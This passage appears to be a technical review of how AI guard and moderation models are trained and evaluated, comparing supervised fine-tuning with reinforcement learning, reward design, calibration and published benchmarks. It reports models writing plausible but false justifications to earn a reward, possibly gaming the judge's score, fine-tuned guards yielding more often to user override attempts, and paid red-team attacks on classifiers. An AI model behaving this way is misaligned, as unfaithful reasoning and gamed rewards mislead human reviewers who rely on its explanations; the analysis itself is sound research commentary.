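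The collapse distorted the team's measurements. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and a model that detects unsupported statements to count factual errors in the reasoning. The error rate fell during training, but mostly because shorter explanations contained fewer statements that could be wrong. A developer who tracked only the error rate would have thought the reasoning was improving.

Another moderation project had the same problem. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) applied GRPO to detecting hateful and propagandistic memes, rewarding correct labels, valid formatting and explanations close in meaning to reference texts. The researchers had to add a term regulating the length of the reasoning to stop the explanations from getting shorter.

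The remaining explanations did not always reflect how the model reached its decision. When the Meta team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it drifted off topic in its reasoning and misread or invented instructions. Starting from an SFT model fixed the structure of the reasoning but led to more false claims about the content or the policy. The model wrote plausible arguments for the label that would earn the reward, whether or not the evidence supported them. GuardAdvisor's keyword reward had produced a different mismatch, with explanations that contradicted the verdict.

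This weakens the case for reinforcement learning without SFT, which gave the most striking results on data efficiency but also produced the reasoning that followed instructions worst. That may be acceptable if a platform uses only the verdict. But if human reviewers read the explanation before deciding an appeal, a fluent but false argument could mislead them, as bad explanations did in the *BIASX* experiment.

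### A reward in four parts

To keep the model reasoning, the team combined four rewards with equal weights:

$$R=\tfrac{1}{4}\big(R_{\text{label}}+R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{length}}+R_{\text{rubric}}\big)$$

The label reward checks the verdict against the expert label, and the format reward checks the structure of the output. The length reward favours reasoning within a target range. For the rubric reward, a judge reads the whole reasoning trace and scores whether it followed the instructions and applied the policy correctly.

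The table shows the results on Task1. The brackets give the paper's intervals for F1.

| Model | Rewards | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Label and format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| Qwen3 8B | + length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| Qwen3 8B | + length and rubric | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Label and format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
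| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | + length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | + length and rubric | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

Liu and colleagues credit the length reward with 7 points of F1 and the rubric with 12, but each figure comes from the model on which that reward worked better. The length reward added nothing for Qwen3, and the rubric added only 6 points for Qwen2.5-VL. The combined gain was more consistent, at 12 points for one model and 13 for the other.

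All the intervals for a given model overlap, so the change at any single step could be due to chance. But both models improved by about the same amount, so the combined gain is less likely to be chance. Adding the rubric also raised both precision and recall in each model, which shifting the threshold normally can't do, so the rubric probably helped the models tell violations from acceptable content.

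The rubric also means that, on messages the model already classifies correctly, most of the training signal comes from the judge and none from the expert label. Suppose all eight rollouts for a message reach the right verdict in the right format. The verdict and format rewards are then the same for every rollout and cancel out, so the advantages depend only on length and the judge's score. GRPO scales up these differences, so the advantages are full-sized even if the judge's scores range only from 0.7 to 0.8.

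*AdaGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model that reasons about several policies at once, identifies this as a general weakness of adding rewards together before GRPO normalises them. The reward that varies most within a group dominates the update, regardless of its importance. *AdaGuard* therefore normalises each reward separately within the group before combining them.

During Meta's training runs, the label reward rose quickly and then levelled off, while the rubric score kept rising for most of the run. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning more of the task's structure, but it could also have been learning to produce outputs that the judge scores highly. The F1 results are stronger evidence because they depend on agreement with labels rather than on the judge's scores.

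For Task3, people had annotated the points that the rubric covers, so the reward could compare the model's reasoning with human answers. Adding this comparison raised AUPRC by 4 points over a reward for label and format alone. This is the closest the study comes to using human feedback on reasoning, but the annotators judged facts about the content, not the model's explanations.

### Scores near 0 and 1

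A platform that wants 90% precision has to rank its flags from most to least certain. Suppose a guard model flags 100 messages, 85 of them correctly, and scores them all above 0.99. If the scores don't help separate correct flags from incorrect ones, precision stays near 85% wherever the operator sets the threshold, and recall at 90% precision (R@P90) is close to zero.

Similarly, on Task3, one of Meta's models caught only 5% of violations at 90% precision, although its AUPRC was 0.77. The team then changed the output to a reflection format without retraining the model. After its reasoning, the model gave an initial verdict, answered short questions about the evidence, such as whether the content included a web address, and gave a final verdict. It then caught 59% of violations at 90% precision, and its AUPRC rose to 0.89.

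This change in scoring added 54 points, while reinforcement learning typically added 5 to 15 points to SFT. R@P90 is unaffected by a shift in the threshold but very sensitive to how a model produces its scores. A comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning is fair only if each model uses a scoring method that suits it.

Yaldiz and colleagues looked into why the scores become so extreme. They sampled 64 answers per prompt from untrained Qwen3 models on the OpenAI moderation data. In 95% to almost 100% of the answers, the model gave its final label a probability above 0.99, whether the label was right or wrong. They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that supported the opposite label. The verdict flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, again with near-certainty. The final label evidently just repeats the conclusion of the preceding text. Reinforcement learning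 can't correct this by favouring rollouts with moderate scores, because there are almost none.

The problem also appears in a guard without a reinforcement learning stage. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), a study from Apple, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's supervised data and tested it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy. But when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, the guard caught only 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it. In one case, an untuned model's estimate of the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% at the start of its reasoning to 99% by the end.

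On a platform that strictly limits false alarms, training a guard model to reason can reduce its performance by more than a second training stage recovers. Several partial remedies exist.

The most direct approach is to sample several reasoning traces and average their scores. In the example with 100 flags, suppose a new trace flags each real violation 95% of the time and each false alarm 60% of the time. If the guard generates four new traces and the operator keeps only messages that all four flag, about 69 violations and 2 false alarms remain, for a precision of 97%. Liu and colleagues found little benefit beyond four traces. Sampling worked best at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, because higher temperatures produced outputs the software couldn't read.

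The reflection format takes less compute because it needs only one trace, but it is less clear why it works. If the last verdict just repeats the earlier conclusion, adding text before it should not make its probability more moderate. Perhaps the answers about the evidence sometimes conflict with the first verdict, which would leave the last one uncertain. The published gain comes from a single task.

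Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores from a direct answer and a reasoned one. In detecting unsupported claims in chatbot answers, the average kept the accuracy of reasoning and most of the recall at low false-alarm rates. Asking a model to state its confidence in words worked less well than reading its probabilities. On several safety datasets, a guard that stated its confidence could not catch anything without exceeding 1% false alarms.

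Developers can also change the training. Yaldiz and colleagues used GRPO for the reasoning but trained the final label with cross-entropy. The target was full confidence in a rollout's label when it was right and an even split between the labels when it was wrong. Accuracy stayed about the same as with GRPO. On the moderation data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.7–12.2 points to 7.1–8.7, compared with 3.5–5.3 for plain SFT. *AdaGuard* reports trying two rewards for well-calibrated probabilities and adopting neither.

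### The hundredfold claim

The study's most quoted finding, that reinforcement learning can be up to 100 times as data-efficient as SFT, is based on 61 examples from Task1.

To select training examples, the team sampled six verdicts from the untrained Qwen3-8B on each of 677 examples, two at each of three temperatures. They called an example "easy" if all six verdicts were right, "hard" if all six were wrong, and a "disagreement" if the verdicts differed. They then trained the model with GRPO on different subsets.

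| Training set | Examples | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 61 | 0.90 | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) |
| Easy | 566 | 0.80 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.84 | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) |
| All | 677 | 0.85 | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) |

The 61 disputed examples did as well as the full set, and better on AUPRC. The easy examples alone did clearly worse, so the choice of examples matters, not just the number.

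Liu and colleagues also conclude that removing hard examples consistently improves performance, but their table doesn't support this. The set without hard examples scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the full set, and its AUPRC was slightly lower too. Scores rose only when the team removed the easy examples as well.

The paper also lists 76 hard, 61 disputed and 566 easy examples, which total 703, not 677. The combined set of 601 implies 540 easy examples, the number given in a trade-press article, PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos*. The 26-example discrepancy probably doesn't affect the main finding, but it makes it unclear what the "easy" row contains.

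The factor of 100 appears to combine two results. Reinforcement learning needed about a tenth as much data as SFT in the main comparison, and selecting only the disputed examples cut the set by a factor of 11, from 677 to 61. But the main comparison used Qwen2.5-VL and reported R@P90, while the selection experiment used Qwen3 and reported F1 and AUPRC. The first factor also reflects a difference in data quality between the SFT and reinforcement learning sets. A direct test would train the same model with both methods, use the same metrics, and include training on 61 randomly chosen examples and SFT on the 61 disputed ones.

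For the same task and model, the best F1 was 0.61 in the experiment comparing rewards and 0.88 in the one comparing subsets. The intervals were also several times narrower in the subset experiment. The two experiments may have used test sets of different sizes, with different shares of violations, which would make their F1 scores incomparable.

The selection method could still save labelling work, because finding disagreements requires only the model's verdicts, not the right answers. A company could run the model six times on each unlabelled post and send experts only the posts where the verdicts differ, which were 9% of the examples here. Meta's team had labels for all 677, so they didn't test this saving.

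Other studies suggest that selecting training examples improves speed more than accuracy. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers for contracts, peer reviews and hospital records that were trained with a label reward. At the start of reinforcement learning on the peer reviews, only 21.9% of examples produced mixed verdicts in eight tries. Dropping uninformative groups during training raised F1 by 0.7 to 1.0 points across the three datasets, and the model reached its peak three to five times faster. The team also had to balance the classes, because otherwise the model predicted that 6% of patients would return to hospital, when the true share was 22%. A moderation model trained on mostly harmless posts could lose recall in the same way.

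Researchers disagree more about the hard examples. Contrary to Meta's recommendation, *BLM-Guard* (2026), which describes a guard for video advertisements, collected examples on which the model failed in all four attempts. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) ranked the examples in a training pool by how often the base model got them right and found that the hardest tenth was the most useful for GRPO.

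Some of this conflict may come from how "hard" is defined. A model that gives the right verdict 5% of the time will usually fail six times in a row, so Meta's filter would classify the example as hard. With 64 rollouts, at least one would be right 96% of the time, and GRPO could use the example for training. Other hard examples may have wrong labels, in which case dropping them helps. The distinction matters for nuanced harm because a filter that removes every consistent failure also removes the disguised violations that the model reliably misses. *DT-Guard* sends consistent failures back to SFT, which at least keeps them in training.

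### Sensitivity to settings, and replication

The results depended heavily on the effective batch size used in training. R@P90 on Task1 was 0.18 with a batch size of 128, 0.81 with 1,024, and 0.85 with 2,048 or more. A developer who used a small batch, because of limited processors or a default setting, could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't work for moderation.

The number of rollouts per input mattered too. The scores below are on a measure that the paper doesn't name.

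| Task | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Task2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The jump on Task1 fits the theory for confident mistakes. When the model has a 2% chance of giving the right verdict, only 15% of groups of 8 contain a correct answer, but 73% of groups of 64 do. The theory doesn't explain the drop from 0.65 to 0.55 at 128 rollouts, which suggests that separate runs can differ by 10 points. Many of the gains from adding the second stage are no larger than that.

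The method also needs more computing power in exchange for using fewer labels. Performance was poor with 0.6 to 1.2 billion training tokens, rose sharply at 2.4 billion and levelled off from 4.8 billion. The team measured 4,600 tokens per second on one GPU for Task2. At that speed, 2.4 billion tokens take about 145 GPU-hours, nearly five times what GuardReasoner's 8B model needed for both of its stages. This is probably worthwhile for a company that waits months for a few thousand expert labels, but a team with plenty of labels and few GPUs might prefer more SFT.

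Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and outsiders can't rerun the experiments because the data and policies are private. Liu and colleagues posted the paper on 23 December 2025, and by February 2026 its public record listed no revision, journal or conference. PPC Land repeated the paper's main claims without examining the missing controls or the overlapping intervals.

The question matters in practice to Meta. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company would cut back on outside moderators and had begun testing tools built on large language models to enforce its rules. This doesn't show that Meta uses the models from this study, or that they work as well on live traffic as on the team's test sets.

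## Released models and outside comparisons

Meta's moderation models are private, but other companies have released guard models or described the ones they run. The companies report supervised training for nearly all of these models. The clear exception is OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether gpt-oss-safeguard, the open version of the same approach, was trained the same way.

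### How the developers trained them

Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard-Gen with SFT alone, according to its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). People labelled some of the 1.19 million training samples, and several Qwen models voted on the labels for others. The guard can also classify a message as "controversial". To find examples of this class, the team trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient, then applied the label to messages outside their training data on which the strict and lenient models disagreed.

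NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. People and AI judges provided the labels, and two larger Qwen models wrote the reasoning. For an earlier guard, Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, NVIDIA shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning to one sentence per example so that the guard would answer faster. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3* also used LoRA, on a synthetic dataset.

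Anthropic's classifiers are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), was trained on synthetic text generated to fit a "constitution", a written account of what is harmful and allowed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and fine-tuned small Claude Haiku models. Salesforce's *SFR-Guard* describes guard models for customer-service software, fine-tuned on data labeled by in-house annotators and language models.

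OpenAI trained its Safety Reasoner with a label reward based on experts' judgements. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) calls gpt-oss-safeguard "post-trained" without describing the method, but it rules out direct optimisation of the model's reasoning. So if there was a reinforcement stage, no judge graded the reasoning, unlike in Meta's study.

In the table, "none described" means that the developer explains the training without mentioning such a stage.

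| Guard | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Reasoner | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | Agreement with experts' judgements |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Yes | None described | None described | Human and AI labels, AI-written reasoning |
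| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Yes | None described | None described | Human and AI labels, AI-written reasoning |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Yes | None described | None described | Human and AI labels |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Yes | None described | None described | Synthetic text based on written rules |
| SFR-Guard | Yes | None described | None described | Human and AI labels |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Yes | None described | Tested, then left out | AI-written labels and explanations |
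| Llama Guard, first version | Yes | None | None | Labels from Meta's red team |

*ExpGuard* describes Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard as fine-tuned or instruction-tuned, which doesn't rule out a further training stage. None of the developers in the table reports training a guard on human comparisons of its outputs.

### OpenAI's models before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard alongside the general models it started from, which removes the differences in base model and size that complicate most comparisons between guards. In the first column below, an answer counts as correct only if the model is right about every policy it was given. The other two columns show F1 scores on public datasets.

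| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

Fine-tuning added 11.5 and 13.8 points on the internal test, but only 2.5 to 4.2 on the public ones. The internal test exaggerates differences because an answer with even one mistake counts as wrong. If each answer covered ten policies and errors were independent, scores of 32.5 and 46.3 would correspond to about 89% and 93% accuracy on each policy. OpenAI may also have fine-tuned on policies like those in its internal test.

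These gains come from all of the fine-tuning together, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, if OpenAI used it. The Safety Reasoner, which did have a reinforcement learning stage, leads on the internal test and slightly on ToxicChat. But its size and base model are undisclosed, and it ties with the open models on the moderation set.

The fine-tuned models also seem more likely to let users override their instructions. When a user message tried to override a system rule, the 20B model followed the rule 51% of the time, down from 64% before fine-tuning, and the 120B model 73%, down from 78%. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it doesn't recommend. The same test would be worth running on classification, because guard models often classify messages from people who want the answer to be "safe".

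### Alibaba's comparison of guards

*YuFeng-XGuard* includes one of the largest published comparisons of guard models, run by Alibaba, which developed YuFeng-XGuard. The table gives average F1 for some of the models.

| Guard | Prompts | Replies | Attack prompts | Safe completion, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 82.8 | 85.7 | 97.6 | 93.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 82.5 | 84.8 | 97.2 | 90.9 |
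| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 78.1 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 77.7 | 83.6 | 93.7 | 79.9 |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | 77.5 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 74.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 77.2 | 81.8 | 92.4 | 83.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 76.6 | 76.6 | 85.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.6 | 72.8 | 77.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 68.1 | 67.9 | 72.4 | 63.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 67.9 | 57.5 | 60.4 | 30.3 |

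Alibaba's 8B model, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, averages 82.8 on prompts, against 77.2 for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether gpt-oss-safeguard had a reinforcement learning stage, so the comparison doesn't show that supervised training works better than reinforcement learning.

About two thirds of the 5.6-point lead comes from one of the ten prompt tests, a benchmark for over-blocking on which Alibaba's model scores 41.9 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 5.8. If both models caught every harmful prompt in that test, these F1 scores would mean that only 3% of gpt-oss-safeguard's flags were correct, compared with 26% for Alibaba's model. That difference should matter to an operator, but it gives one dataset a large effect on the average. Over the other nine tests, Alibaba's model averages 87.3, while gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard in strict mode both average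 85.2.

Another part of the lead comes from S-Eval, a benchmark that some of the same researchers built and whose data was a foundation of the guard's training set. Without S-Eval, the averages are 86.7 and 85.2. The attack tests have a similar problem, since two of the three come from Alibaba or its researchers. On the third, StrongReject, the scores are 100 and 99.2, too close to the maximum to tell the models apart.

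Alibaba trained the 0.6B model to copy the 8B model's output probabilities, without any reinforcement learning. In the table, it scores within half a point of the 8B model on prompts and attacks. It also outscores models more than ten times its size, though it has the same advantage on S-Eval as the 8B model.

### One guard, several scores

Published scores for the same guard model often differ by more than the gap between first and fifth place. The table compares F1 scores reported by OpenAI, the Qwen team and Alibaba's YuFeng team.

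| What changed | Guard and test | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written policy (OpenAI's, then Alibaba's) | gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, ToxicChat | 79.9 | 71.0 |
| How "controversial" counts (unsafe, then safe) | Qwen3Guard 8B, ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| How "controversial" counts (unsafe, then safe) | Qwen3Guard 8B, Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Who ran the test (Qwen, then YuFeng) | ShieldGemma 9B, Aegis | 70.3 | 79.8 |
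| Who ran the test (Qwen, then YuFeng) | WildGuard 7B, ToxicChat | 70.8 | 64.1 |

The first row compares the same model under two different policies. Alibaba gave it the annotation standards used to label its own guard's training data, while OpenAI gave it a short prompt adapted from OpenAI's internal policies. Other settings may explain part of the 9-point difference, but the difference is larger than the lead Alibaba's guard has in the prompt ranking.

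Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on its operating point. Treating controversial messages as unsafe raises its score on Aegis and lowers it on ToxicChat, by about 14 or 15 points in each case. The Qwen team picked the better mode for each of its seven English prompt tests, which gives the 8B guard an average of 90.0, but an operator has to choose one mode before seeing the traffic. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 listed in the same table for PolyGuard, another released guard.

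Even the ranking of the models differs between evaluations. ShieldGemma scores just above WildGuard (81.7 to 80.6) in Salesforce's averages over public benchmarks, but WildGuard leads it by more than 15 points in the Qwen team's English prompt tests. Salesforce's own guards lead the next best by 1.6 points on public tests and by 7.5 on private tests from its line of business, which suggests that training on data close to the operator's traffic helps a good deal.

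Differences of this size would hide the effect of a reinforcement stage in any ranking. In Alibaba's ablation, that effect was between 0.4 and 2.2 points, depending on whether the label or the explanation came first. Two guards in a ranking usually also differ in base model, size, training data, policy and threshold, and any of these could produce or hide a two-point gap.

The rankings suggest that a guard model doesn't need reinforcement learning to be competitive. Qwen3Guard and both sizes of YuFeng-XGuard were trained only with SFT, yet they compete well with gpt-oss-safeguard, a larger model that reasons before it answers. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks.

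### The Artificial Analysis benchmark

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, partnered with NVIDIA to test guards, including several of NVIDIA's own. Artificial Analysis says it ran the analysis independently, and it published the prompt for every model.

Each guard classified 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The overall score is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so one XSTest prompt carries about eleven times as much weight as one from ToxicChat. This weighting favours guards that avoid over-blocking. The institute AI2 made both WildGuardTest and WildGuard, so WildGuard may have an advantage on a third of the score. The comparison did not test how well the guards classify chatbot replies.

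Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity, and concludes that no single guard is best. Stricter guards catch more harm but block more harmless prompts, while more permissive ones catch less harm and block fewer harmless prompts. It recommends stricter guards for products such as clinical tools and more permissive ones for consumer chat. But it reports each guard at only one operating point, so some of these differences may come from the threshold alone.

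The policies also differ between guards. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard used their built-in instructions. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and a guideline for ShieldGemma that is broader than the four categories Google advertises for it. The general gpt-oss models were also tested, but with a shorter instruction than gpt-oss-safeguard received, so a gap between them and gpt-oss-safeguard would reflect both the fine-tuning and the prompt.

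The benchmark includes a few controlled comparisons, but they test the effect of reasoning, not reinforcement learning. It ran Nemotron Reasoning 4B and IBM's Granite Guardian twice each, once with written reasoning and once without. Each model's parameters are the same in both runs, so any change in accuracy or delay comes from the reasoning.

Artificial Analysis measured the delay for one request at a time, until the guard finished writing. Llama Guard gives its verdict in the first token, but the measured delay includes the time it takes to list the violated categories, so an operator who needs only the verdict would wait less. All the guards ran on the same class of processor except OpenAI's moderation service, which Artificial Analysis could reach only through OpenAI's servers.

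### What reasoning costs

A guard writes its output one token at a time, so the delay grows roughly with the length of the reasoning:

$$\text{delay}\approx t_{\text{read}}+\frac{n}{v}$$

Here $t_{\text{read}}$ is the time to read the message, $n$ the number of tokens in the output and $v$ the writing speed. At an assumed 200 tokens per second, a 17-token verdict takes under a tenth of a second to write and GuardReasoner's 260 tokens take 1.3 seconds. Adding a one-sentence trace of the kind NVIDIA trains on, perhaps 40 tokens long, to the verdict would bring the total to about 0.3 seconds.

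GuardReasoner's published times, 14 milliseconds without reasoning and 36 with it, are almost certainly averages over many messages processed in parallel, because generating 243 extra tokens in 22 milliseconds would require a speed of 11,000 tokens per second. These averages are useful for estimating how many processors a platform needs. The much longer times Artificial Analysis measured are closer to what a user waiting for a single answer experiences.

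The guard's position also affects how long users wait. A check on the user's message can run while the main model starts work, which hides some of the delay. A check on the reply may force the product to hold text back until the guard has finished.

Reasoning slows a guard down, and whether it also improves accuracy depends on how the guard was trained. NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 with and without reasoning on nine sets of custom policies. With reasoning, the average over four of them fell from 0.88 to 0.87, and the average over the other five rose from 0.82 to 0.83. Individual scores changed a lot more. For example, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.83 under a game developer's policy and fell from 0.86 to 0.73 under a film producer's.

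A general model with no guard training gains far more from reasoning. In one of Alibaba's tests, the policy adds a new rule for an online shop, such as a ban on selling certain goods. Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 0.49 when it answered at once and 0.92 when it reasoned first. Alibaba's guard, YuFeng-XGuard, reached 0.91 without reasoning, after SFT on policies that added, widened or narrowed rules. When the test widened or narrowed an existing rule, reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's F1 from 0.07 to 0.71, and YuFeng-XGuard scored 0.75. Alibaba built both the tests and the guard, so these scores may overstate how well the guard performs. The results still suggest that supervised training can teach a guard to apply new or changed rules without the reasoning that a model with no guard training needs.

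Companies that use a slow classifier avoid running it on everything. At OpenAI, small, fast classifiers pick out messages about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and the Safety Reasoner runs only on those. Sometimes it runs while the user already sees the answer, and OpenAI steps in afterwards if something is wrong. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing in some recent launches.

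If the first classifier in such a cascade uses $c_1$ compute per message, the second uses $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $f$ of the traffic, the average compute per message is $c_1+f\,c_2$. In one of Anthropic's systems, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of exchanges, so the average was about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the first classifier with a probe, a small linear model that reads the activations the chatbot has already computed. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the finished system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23% for the original.

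### Disguised replies and live traffic

In a rare comparison at matched thresholds from Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to each refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public dataset, then paid people to attack them. The older system judged prompts and replies separately, while the newer one read each reply together with its prompt, which should help when a reply looks innocent on its own. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the newer one.

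That is about half the rate, but the numbers are small. If both systems were equally strong, the newer one would still have two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses about a quarter of the time by chance. The idea is still attractive because it required no special training. The team gave its ordinary prompt classifier the reply as well as the prompt.

Anthropic also reports that the original system refused 0.38% of production traffic, while the new one, running in the background without blocking anything, flagged 0.05%. Since very few users ask about weapons of this kind, most of the extra refusals were probably false alarms. The team couldn't use live traffic to measure how much harm either system missed, so it relied on more than 1,700 hours of attacks for that.

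Between the two systems, Anthropic changed the underlying models, what the classifier reads and the whole arrangement of stages, but it does not describe adding reinforcement learning. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning to train its Safety Reasoner. It describes the tool's role in ChatGPT Agent and the video generator Sora 2 but does not report error rates on live traffic from before and after that training.
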